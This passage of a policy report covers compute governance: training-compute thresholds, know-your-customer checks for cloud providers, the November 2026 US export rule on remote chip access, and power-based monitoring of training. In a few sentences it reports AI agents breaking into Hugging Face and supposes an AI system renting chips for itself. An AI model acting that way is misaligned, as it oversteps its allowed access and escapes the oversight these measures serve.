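Defenders mostly accept these facts and make a more limited case for thresholds. Ansari calls a threshold a useful pre-screen but not a whole system of regulation. Officials use it to decide which models to examine more closely, then rely on tests of what those models can do. The European rules work this way, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

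A dangerous model below the threshold may escape regulators' attention altogether, which is a more serious mistake than covering a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model only has to do some paperwork, and that expense is small compared with a training bill of $20 million or more. This is a reason to set a lower threshold with light duties, as long as officials have enough staff to read what they receive.

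The Commission may change the European threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, though the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can readily tell in advance whether a compute threshold will apply to them, but would struggle to do so with a definition based on capabilities.

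But regulators revising a threshold must decide whether to raise or lower it. To cover the leading models, they must raise it about fourfold a year, in line with the largest training runs. To cover every model above a fixed level of danger, they must lower it by a factor of about 2.55 a year as methods improve. Starting from 10^26, the two approaches give 1.6 × 10^27 and 1.5 × 10^25 after two years, a hundredfold difference. California's law directs the department to follow the frontier, though its preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that further laws may then be needed.

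MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. This would keep a fixed cap effective for longer, but the restriction would cover academics who have never rented a chip.

The remaining option is to regulate companies instead of single models. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue tier. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have varied duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Company-wide rules can cover experiments, internal agents and safety staff, which a count of the computing power used for a finished model leaves out. Goemans and colleagues want such rules to complement those for models, not replace them. Company rules alone would miss small groups working with downloaded models.

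A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would go much further. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require large frontier developers to publish independently verified monthly figures on how they divide compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. It would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The cap would not apply to universities unless they became large frontier developers. It would also be harder to evade than a limit on one model, such as OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra, because a developer could not avoid it by moving chips to other models.

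## Identity checks and record keeping by cloud providers

A compute threshold has no effect unless someone counts the computation and knows who ordered it. Cloud providers already count chip-hours to bill customers, but they may know little about them beyond a name and a credit card. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that American providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. They proposed such a duty for the largest orders.

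### A check borrowed from banks

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from the fight against money laundering. American banks must identify their clients and the people who own or control client companies, examine risky clients more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to do much the same for customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model.

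The government would first set a threshold in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the level of leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keep a running total, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. This should rarely happen. Orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, which can ask for documents before anyone signs.

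The customer then has to prove its identity. A company supplies proof of incorporation, its registered address and a list of directors and senior managers. It also names its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. The provider records each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and checks the details against official registries.

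The customer also explains in general terms what it will use the chips for and whether it will sublet any. The provider then watches for changes, such as an order that grows beyond what the stated project needs.

The provider would send the government only the cases that match a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim list possible criteria, including sanctions, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need. The last criterion would also fit any company planning the next frontier model. The government could order the provider to pause or end the service.

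Egan and Heim add in a footnote that the checks could also stop an AI system from renting chips for itself. Such an attempt has seemed less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The history of banking suggests that such a scheme needs enforcement from the start. For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. The rules are still changing. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), FinCEN proposed three key changes in November 2026 to how banks collect information on the owners of business accounts, including how often they collect it.

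### What providers can do, and what they already know

Identity checks are only part of what a provider could contribute. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe four roles:

- **Securing:** the provider protects customers' models and data from theft.
- **Keeping records:** it stores information about customers and their use of chips, so that investigators can later find out who was behind an incident.
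- **Verifying:** it actively checks who customers are and whether their use matches what they declared.
- **Enforcing:** it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues think that cloud providers' current security can stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Providers can easily close an account, and routinely do. To block one dangerous model while letting the customer's other work continue, they would have to inspect the customer's code or data.

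The table summarises their account of what providers can see.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours used | The most computation the customer can have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic of a cluster | What kind of job is running | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
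| Activity of chips and memory in each server | What kind of job is running | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | What the customer is building | No | Not applicable |

Billing records alone put a ceiling on any training run: the total if every chip had worked at its peak speed the whole time.

A university group that books 64 H100s for four days can perform at most 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit. Both figures are far below the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the provider can rule out a run above it without knowing whether the group trained a language model or simulated galaxies.

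The ceiling is less informative for a large customer, because one big training run, fifty small ones or months of inference could all produce the same total. To tell these apart, a provider needs the customer's own description of the work or signals such as power use, which the section on technical monitoring covers.

Heim and colleagues also distinguish keeping records from reporting them. A provider could store most information itself and release it only in response to a warrant or another legal demand. For the few customers working at frontier scale, they suggest the more thorough checks that banks use on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's owners.

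### The American proposal of January 2024

The US government first took an interest in cloud customers because of hacking. In 2020 it emerged that hackers linked to Russia had carried out a major breach of American government networks, partly by exploiting Microsoft's cloud services. President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, recount how the plan stalled after industry objected. It returned with an additional purpose after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on foreign customers who train powerful AI models.

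The Commerce Department published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal sets no compute threshold for identity checks. They apply to any account on which a customer can run its own software, including a free trial.

A provider would have to determine whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". If they were, the rule would require nothing more. The provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

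The rule would also require a provider to notify Commerce within 15 days of learning of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model suited to malicious hacking. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's security practices and any serious breaches in the past four years. Projects that became large enough partway through would also have to be reported. The proposal did not set a size threshold in FLOP, because Commerce intended to define the technical conditions separately.

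Allison and Triolo note that providers would depend on customers for much of this information. Providers can see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but not whether its model weights have been stolen.

The proposal would make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers, which rent computing power from a provider and rent it out again. Otherwise, resellers could serve customers the provider had turned away. Each reseller would need its own written identification programme, which the American provider would certify to Commerce every year. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

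Commerce could also prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries linked to hacking. Each measure would last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it. The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rule would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

The proposed rule is not in force. Officials aimed to issue final rules before the end of 2024, according to Allison and Triolo, who thought complaints were unlikely to stop the plan. But FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no corresponding final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which was one of the two orders behind the proposal and the one that dealt with training AI. Providers have a newer reason to look into customers' ownership, because an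 export rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends partly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### From compulsory checks to voluntary reports

Some members of Congress have tried to revive the idea. A draft bill from January (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to share the results with intelligence and cybersecurity agencies when certain foreign entities were involved.

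U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) followed on 30 June as H.R. 9546 and is much more modest. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), existing law generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. A provider that reports a suspicious customer therefore takes a legal risk. The bill would let providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries.

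Moolenaar says in the same announcement that the bill will require providers to verify their users' identity, which doesn't match the voluntary reporting described two paragraphs earlier. If the bill covers only reporting, it would help providers that already suspect a customer but give no provider a reason to look for suspicious customers. A careful provider would find more of them than a careless one, and lose more business by reporting them.

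### A student, a university group and a start-up

A doctoral student with $300 in cloud credit could buy about 100 H100-hours at the November market rate, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is about 1/150,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4, so Egan and Heim's scheme would not affect her.

The 2024 proposal would cover researchers who use free credit, because they still need an account. It defines a U.S. person to include anyone located in the United States, so an Indian student in Boston would count as one, and the provider would have nothing more to do under the rule once it had established this. If she opened the account from Delhi, the provider would have to verify her identity and keep her details for two years after she last logged in. The Cloud Security Act would affect her only if the provider suspected misuse connected to an adversary.

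A group at an American university might work with a partner laboratory in Germany to compare three training recipes. The six training runs would need about 24,600 chip-hours, or 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still 1/600 of GPT-4's total. Egan and Heim's scheme would again require nothing of the group.

Under the 2024 proposal, the provider's duty to check identities would depend heavily on who signed the contract. If the American university held the account, its German partners could log in without becoming customers, and the account would probably be exempt. If the German laboratory held it, the provider would have to identify the laboratory and whoever exercised "substantial control" over it, though it isn't obvious who that is at a public university.

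Read literally, the proposal could create more work for universities. A German university that passed on some of its cloud time to another institution might count as a foreign reseller and need a written identification programme. An American university that gave outsiders free time on its own cluster might count as a provider, because the definition includes complimentary services. Commerce probably didn't intend to cover either case, but a final rule would need to exclude them clearly.

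The group could prepare by deciding early who will hold the account, listing everyone who can log in, and keeping a one-page description of the project. The university's research office probably has most of this already. These records would matter more if the group had a partner in China, because under the Cloud Security Act a provider could report the group on suspicion alone.

The third customer is a start-up that wants 4,000 H100s for 90 days, costing about $25 million. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider's sales team would ask for the company's papers and ask about its owners, source of funding and plans. Whether the order crosses the threshold depends on how the provider counts computing use. If it assumes that every chip runs at peak speed, the start-up passes GPT-4's level after 61 days. If it assumes 40% utilisation, the start-up reaches only 59% of that level by the end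 of the 90 days and triggers only the first warning. Counting at peak speed is simpler and leaves less to argue about, but it subjects more customers to the checks.

If a French start-up rented chips to train a model, the 2024 proposal would require the cloud provider to verify the start-up's identity and, if the model met the Commerce Department's conditions, report the training. The provider would have to do neither for an American start-up with American owners that trained the same model on the same chips. That distinction made sense for a rule about foreign hackers, but an accident with a dangerous model would be just as harmful if the developer were American. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the record keeping to domestic customers working at frontier scale.

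### Privacy and the cost of compliance

The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) objected that the proposed rule would make providers give the Commerce Department customer information and transaction records. The Stored Communications Act requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant first. The Cloud Security Act addresses this conflict by changing the law, but a company's compliance staff would then make a decision that often belongs to a judge. CDT also warned that the identity data collected by providers would attract hackers.

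Egan and Heim avoid much of the privacy problem by setting a high computing threshold and using data that providers already have. Their scheme would collect the home addresses of perhaps a few dozen company owners, whereas the 2024 proposal would collect those of foreign students with free trials. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, and that customers at frontier scale are companies.

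A scheme that starts with billing data may expand to other data. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that governments could make providers inspect and disclose much more than usage and transactions, because officials may want to know whether a customer is building a dangerous model or a harmless one of the same size. Usage totals can't show the difference. A law could limit this risk by listing the data that providers must keep and requiring a court order for anything else.

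Small providers would find the 2024 proposal hardest to comply with. Every American provider, whatever its size, would need a written programme and a yearly certification, though the programme could vary with the size of the business, and a pure reseller could adopt its supplier's. Providers with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but setting up such a programme also takes staff and money. For equivalent costs in banking, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

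i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked that providers be able to rely on what customers certify about their AI models. This would be cheap, and a false certificate would at least give prosecutors something to use, but it would tell the government little about a customer who was willing to lie. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

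For AI training, a high threshold avoids most of the cost of these checks. A provider with 100 H100s would need more than six years at peak speed to match the computation used to train GPT-4. A rule could exempt such a provider entirely, because no customer could train a model like that there in a useful time.

### Customers who leave or divide their orders

Customers who dislike the checks could rent from a provider in another country. This is harder for large orders, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the 2024 proposal would also have covered their foreign branches and resellers. But strict American rules could help foreign competitors grow. Allied governments may encourage this growth because they don't want the US government to receive details of their companies' training runs. Allison and Triolo cite French AI experts who warned President Macron about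 risks to privacy and trade secrets and thought the American plans could slow AI development elsewhere.

Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then exchange selected information. American providers would only confirm that a customer had notified its government. This would address much of the allies' complaint, but it would work only among countries that trusted one another's regulators. China would be the hardest to include. Egan and Heim also want an international body modelled on the one that sets standards against money laundering. As a last resort, they say, the United States could withhold chips from countries that refused to take part.

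Customers might also try to stay below a threshold by dividing their work among several accounts or providers. Bank customers did this when banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime. A large pretraining run is harder to divide than a bank deposit, but inference and much of reinforcement learning are easier to spread out. Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't cover large-scale inference, which is a serious gap if the danger comes from running millions of copies of a model.

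Providers could compare customer lists to find customers who split orders among several companies. A method called private set intersection lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the others. Competition law may limit what they can share, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance. American authorities have already said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise competition concerns.

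### Companies that own their data centres

Customer checks work only if providers are willing to refuse customers. Anthropic pays SpaceX and Amazon billions of dollars a year, and both companies would be reluctant to cut it off over a missing document. A regulator would therefore need to inspect the providers too, and Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations.

A company that trains models on its own chips has no outside provider to check it. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division worked mostly in their owners' data centres and together accounted for just over half of the compute used by the five leading developers. The 2024 proposal covered services offered to customers, so it would have left out most of this work.

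Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company can't escape them by saying it has no customer. Egan and Heim are open to this but think it would probably need a new executive order. Even then, Google's cloud division would be checking Google's AI researchers, and both answer to the same chief executive. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring a yearly outside audit of the developer, whoever owns the chips.

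## Export controls on renting advanced chips from abroad

The American plan to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers never took effect, but an export rule now gives the operators of many data centres outside the United States a strong reason to find out who is renting from them. Since 19 November 2026, they have needed an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes part of a gap that had existed since the chip controls began, which let Chinese companies legally rent the best AI chips even though they couldn't buy them.

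### Why renting was legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). These rules applied to chips that crossed a border, and renting a chip from abroad doesn't require moving it.

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data-centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent remote access to them to a company in Shenzhen that was not allowed to own them.

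One argument for leaving rentals unrestricted, as Heim and Egan noted, was that a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips, while a seller cannot do so after a sale. But the US government could use that advantage only against customers it knew about, and nobody was required to tell it who the customers were.

### Shenzhen University and Megaspeed

In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing Chinese procurement documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university bought the access through a Chinese intermediary. It would have needed an American licence to import either chip, but not to rent one. Reuters did not report that the university or Amazon had broken the law.

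At the November 2026 market rate, $28,000 would rent only about 9,500 H100-hours, slightly less than a beginner's award from Britain's AI Research Resource. The case is good evidence that the gap existed, but not that anyone used it to build something dangerous.

The suspicions about Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, involve far more money. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Chinese executive helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At the H100's release price, $12 billion would buy about 350,000 chips, though some of the money may have paid for servers and networks.

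An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), states as fact that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. It reports only a suspicion that the company also diverted chips to China in violation of export controls, and cites no court ruling or official finding. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, treats even the rentals as suspected.

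If Megaspeed shipped restricted chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. The legality of renting out such chips from Malaysia is harder to judge. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence for advanced chips meant "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. BIS could argue that chips a data centre bought to serve one Chinese client were "for" that client. The November rule also makes assertions about the legality of earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable, and a data centre that relied on the 2009 opinion would certainly contest them.

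Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a few days before BIS issued the rule, amid scrutiny of his ties to the executive who had previously led Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but officials and members of Congress had been working on the problem for much longer.

### Two earlier attempts

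In January 2026 BIS set conditions on remote users in a rule that otherwise made it easier to sell chips to China. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers Nvidia's H200, which is roughly an H100 with more memory, and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to send these chips to China or Macau, but it now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

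Several of these conditions are about renting. The exporter must describe how the buyer will check its own customers and keep out military users and organisations on BIS's blacklists. It must also list every intended remote user of rented chips who is in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them. The conditions set no minimum size, so a university in Shanghai that planned to rent a single H200 would have to be listed. A buyer that rents out chips must also promise not to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not covered by the licence without BIS's permission.

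Other conditions are meant to protect American supply. For each chip model, the total computing power a manufacturer exports to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. These conditions are easier to enforce than those on remote users, because BIS would struggle to find out who logs in to a Chinese data centre years after the chips arrive.

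The other attempt is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced in 2025. It would extend export controls to remote access, so that the government could require a licence to rent a chip as it does to ship one. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it is not law.

### What the November rule requires

BIS issued the new rule without waiting for Congress. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. BIS put the rule into effect before asking for comments, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

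The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide such companies with a "significant" volume of computing power. In US export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

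BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that BIS will decide on these licences case by case. Under the January policy, however, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence to a Chinese company that wants to own H200s in Malaysia. Oddly, the same company has a better chance of a licence if it rents the chips there or buys them for use in China.

The owner or operator of a data centre needs a licence once it starts to provide Chinese customers with a significant volume of computing power, even if it bought the chips before it had those customers. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

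"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster says data centres count as linked if their operator has networked them to work as one, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

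Recommender systems, the programs that choose products or posts to show people, are exempt if a company uses them commercially. Chinese shopping and social media companies need a lot of computing power to run these systems, and BIS does not consider this use the same kind of threat.

Under the other major part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

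The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some AI models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

Chinese customers can apparently still rent chips inside the United States. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but a company that installs chips in Virginia neither exports them nor transfers them within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by regulating access to chips instead of their movement.

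### How much computing power the limit allows

The export regulations calculate total processing performance (TPP) from a chip's peak speed and the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Its TPP is about 15,830 either way. TPP therefore avoids the problem with President Biden's 2023 order, which covered twice as many H100s at one precision as at the other.

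The limit therefore allows a data centre to provide

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

without a licence. Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast, so the limit is roughly 300 of them, or just over four standard racks. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The table shows how long they would take to reach some of the totals in earlier sections.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s at 40% utilisation |
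|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 46 days |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 100 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | nearly 13 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | over 2 years |
| California, New York and Illinois threshold | 10^26 | over 10 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | about a century |

BIS evidently wants to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad, not to stop them from renting chips altogether. A company that stays below the limit can fine-tune large models and pretrain decent small ones. It could even match GPT-4's training run, but this would take more than two years and produce a model that is already well out of date.

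The limit does much less to control how Chinese companies use finished models, although BIS gives "training or running" advanced models as reasons for the rule. By the rough estimate used earlier, 758 H100s could run more than 7,000 copies of a large model, ten times the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A group that wanted to use an open-weight model for hacking could rent all the chips it needed without a licence.

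The limit also applies to computing capacity, not total use. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay below the limit while doing about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that rented 800 for a weekend would exceed it, despite doing only about 1/300 as much arithmetic. The rule is easy to apply because an operator only has to count chips, but it is a crude measure of what a customer could build.

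The rule depends above all on who the customer is. It would not stop an American company from renting a million chips to train a model with dangerous abilities. BIS is concerned with military and intelligence threats from particular countries, whereas the argument about hoarded computing power applies to any actor with enough chips.

### Can BIS enforce it?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true only of the newest chips, because BIS has been willing to consider allowing H200 sales to China since January.

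BIS depends heavily on foreign data centre operators to enforce the rule. They must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. BIS can't easily inspect a data centre in Johor, but it can deny the operator more chips. That threat is serious for a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

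A determined customer still has several ways around the limit. It could set up a company headquartered in Singapore and hide the Chinese parent behind other owners. It could also rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres with no links between them, which would work for inference and much of reinforcement learning, but not for pretraining a large model. Lawyers are likely to ask BIS before the comment period closes whether ten sites become "linked" when one customer connects them over the internet.

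The exemption for recommender systems may be the hardest part to police. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos and then use them to train a language model. The customer, contract and number of chips would all be correct, so the operator would need some way to tell what the chips were computing.

BIS also plans to put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. The United States may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences for chips or downgrade their status in the export control system. It probably would not do this to a formal ally such as Thailand, but the threat alone may persuade some governments to inspect their data centres.

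### Other countries and Chinese chips

The rule burdens the five added countries most. A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a licence before receiving advanced chips, while Amazon or Microsoft can equip a data centre in the same city under the exemption. Some customers will go to the American company because it can deliver sooner. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so a rule meant to keep computing power from China may also give American companies a larger share of it.

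For most of the world, the rule is lighter than its predecessor, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Morrison Foerster says the earlier rule drew protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. Under the new rule, a data centre in Japan or Germany with no large customers from embargoed countries mainly has to check who its customers are.

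Critics also argue that the controls encourage China to make better chips itself. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, called the controls a failure for this reason in May 2025. He wasn't neutral, because Nvidia was losing sales in China, but the logic is sound. A Chinese developer that can't rent H100s has more reason to buy from Huawei and rewrite its software for Huawei's chips, and after doing that work it may not switch back.

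On the other side, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Both men may be right, because controls can cause a shortage now and create a stronger competitor later. The shortage should last for some time, because China's chipmakers can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and so can't quickly increase production to meet the extra demand. An American government will accept the risk of a stronger Huawei if it expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI, but it should worry more about that risk if it expects a long competition.

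### Universities, foreign students and joint projects

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the rule covers Chinese universities. BIS mostly writes about "companies", which doesn't normally include public universities, but at one point it describes the control as applying to any "entity" with headquarters in an embargoed country. A cautious data centre operator would assume that universities count. The question rarely matters, since few academic projects use anywhere near the limit of 758 H100s at once. A cluster of that size could provide the 9,500 chip-hours that Shenzhen University bought in half a day, so the rule would not have stopped that purchase, which did much to publicise the gap.

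Foreign students should be largely unaffected, because the controls depend on where an organisation has its headquarters rather than on the user's nationality. For example, when a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Bristol trains a model on Isambard-AI, Bristol is providing computing power to one of its own researchers. It is less clear how the controls apply to a visiting student who is still enrolled at a university in Shenzhen, or to a campus that a Western university runs in China with a Chinese partner.

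Joint projects need more care, because the rule covers computing power that a data centre provides indirectly. If a British university held an allocation and a laboratory in Beijing logged in to use it, BIS could treat the chips as serving the laboratory. The largest British award would keep about 160 chips busy for a year, and their combined TPP would be 2.5 million, a fifth of the limit. But Isambard-AI has a total TPP of about 86 million, so a team could use a 10,000-hour award in ten hours by running 1,000 chips at once. Doing so for the Beijing laboratory would briefly put the project over the limit.

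A research group with Chinese partners should find out who employs each person who can log in, and give those partners access to fewer than about 750 H100s or the equivalent. It should also check the partners against BIS's Entity List, which names organisations, including several Chinese universities, that need a licence for any amount of American technology. Most universities that do this kind of research have an export control office that can run the check in a few minutes.

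Universities in the five added countries are the most directly affected, even if they have no connection with China. A supplier shipping one server with eight H100s to the University of São Paulo now needs a licence, unless one of the remaining exceptions applies. A data centre in Japan, however, can rent 700 H100s to a company from Shenzhen without a licence.

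## Technical monitoring of what chips are used for

Workload monitoring means inferring what kind of computation chips are doing from outside signs, such as power draw. It could help a data centre in Malaysia check that a Chinese customer is using its chips for the exempt recommender systems, and help regulators check the training figures that developers report.

### Why training has a rhythm

The chips in a training run are synchronised, pooling their results before each new batch. They draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange data. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effect on power grids. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by around 30% during each exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) reports a much larger drop for big clusters of modern chips, whose power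 draw may fall by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second.

During inference, requests arrive at random, and the software adds and removes them at every step. The chips therefore don't pause together as they do in training, and power demand fluctuates without a regular pattern. Data traffic also differs from training because separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data.

Grid engineers have noticed the rhythm from outside the data centers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Dominion, an electricity company in Virginia, found a swing of about 0.4 cycles a second in a year of grid recordings and at first mistook it for a stability problem. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that the body that oversees grid reliability in North America calls such swings "periodic, repetitive,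 and sustained".

Utilities want to eliminate these swings in power demand. Southern Company, another American utility, now limits them to 10 megawatts when they repeat between 0.1 and 5 times a second. The 300,000 H100s needed to match GPT-6 Astra in three months draw 210 megawatts at full power, so a 30% drop would be a swing of about 60 megawatts. Operators of such clusters will have to smooth their demand, which will make the pattern fainter at the grid connection even if they aren't trying to hide anything. A monitor would then need a meter closer to the chips.

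### Finding the rhythm at a power meter

In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often attempts to detect AI training from power use raise false alarms. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimated the rate using simulated data.

Researchers simulated a data centre in which one main job, either a training run or inference, takes up to 90% of the computing equipment's peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. For each setting, they compared 200 five-minute recordings with training as the main job to 200 with inference, and they set the alarm so that 1% of the inference recordings would trigger it.

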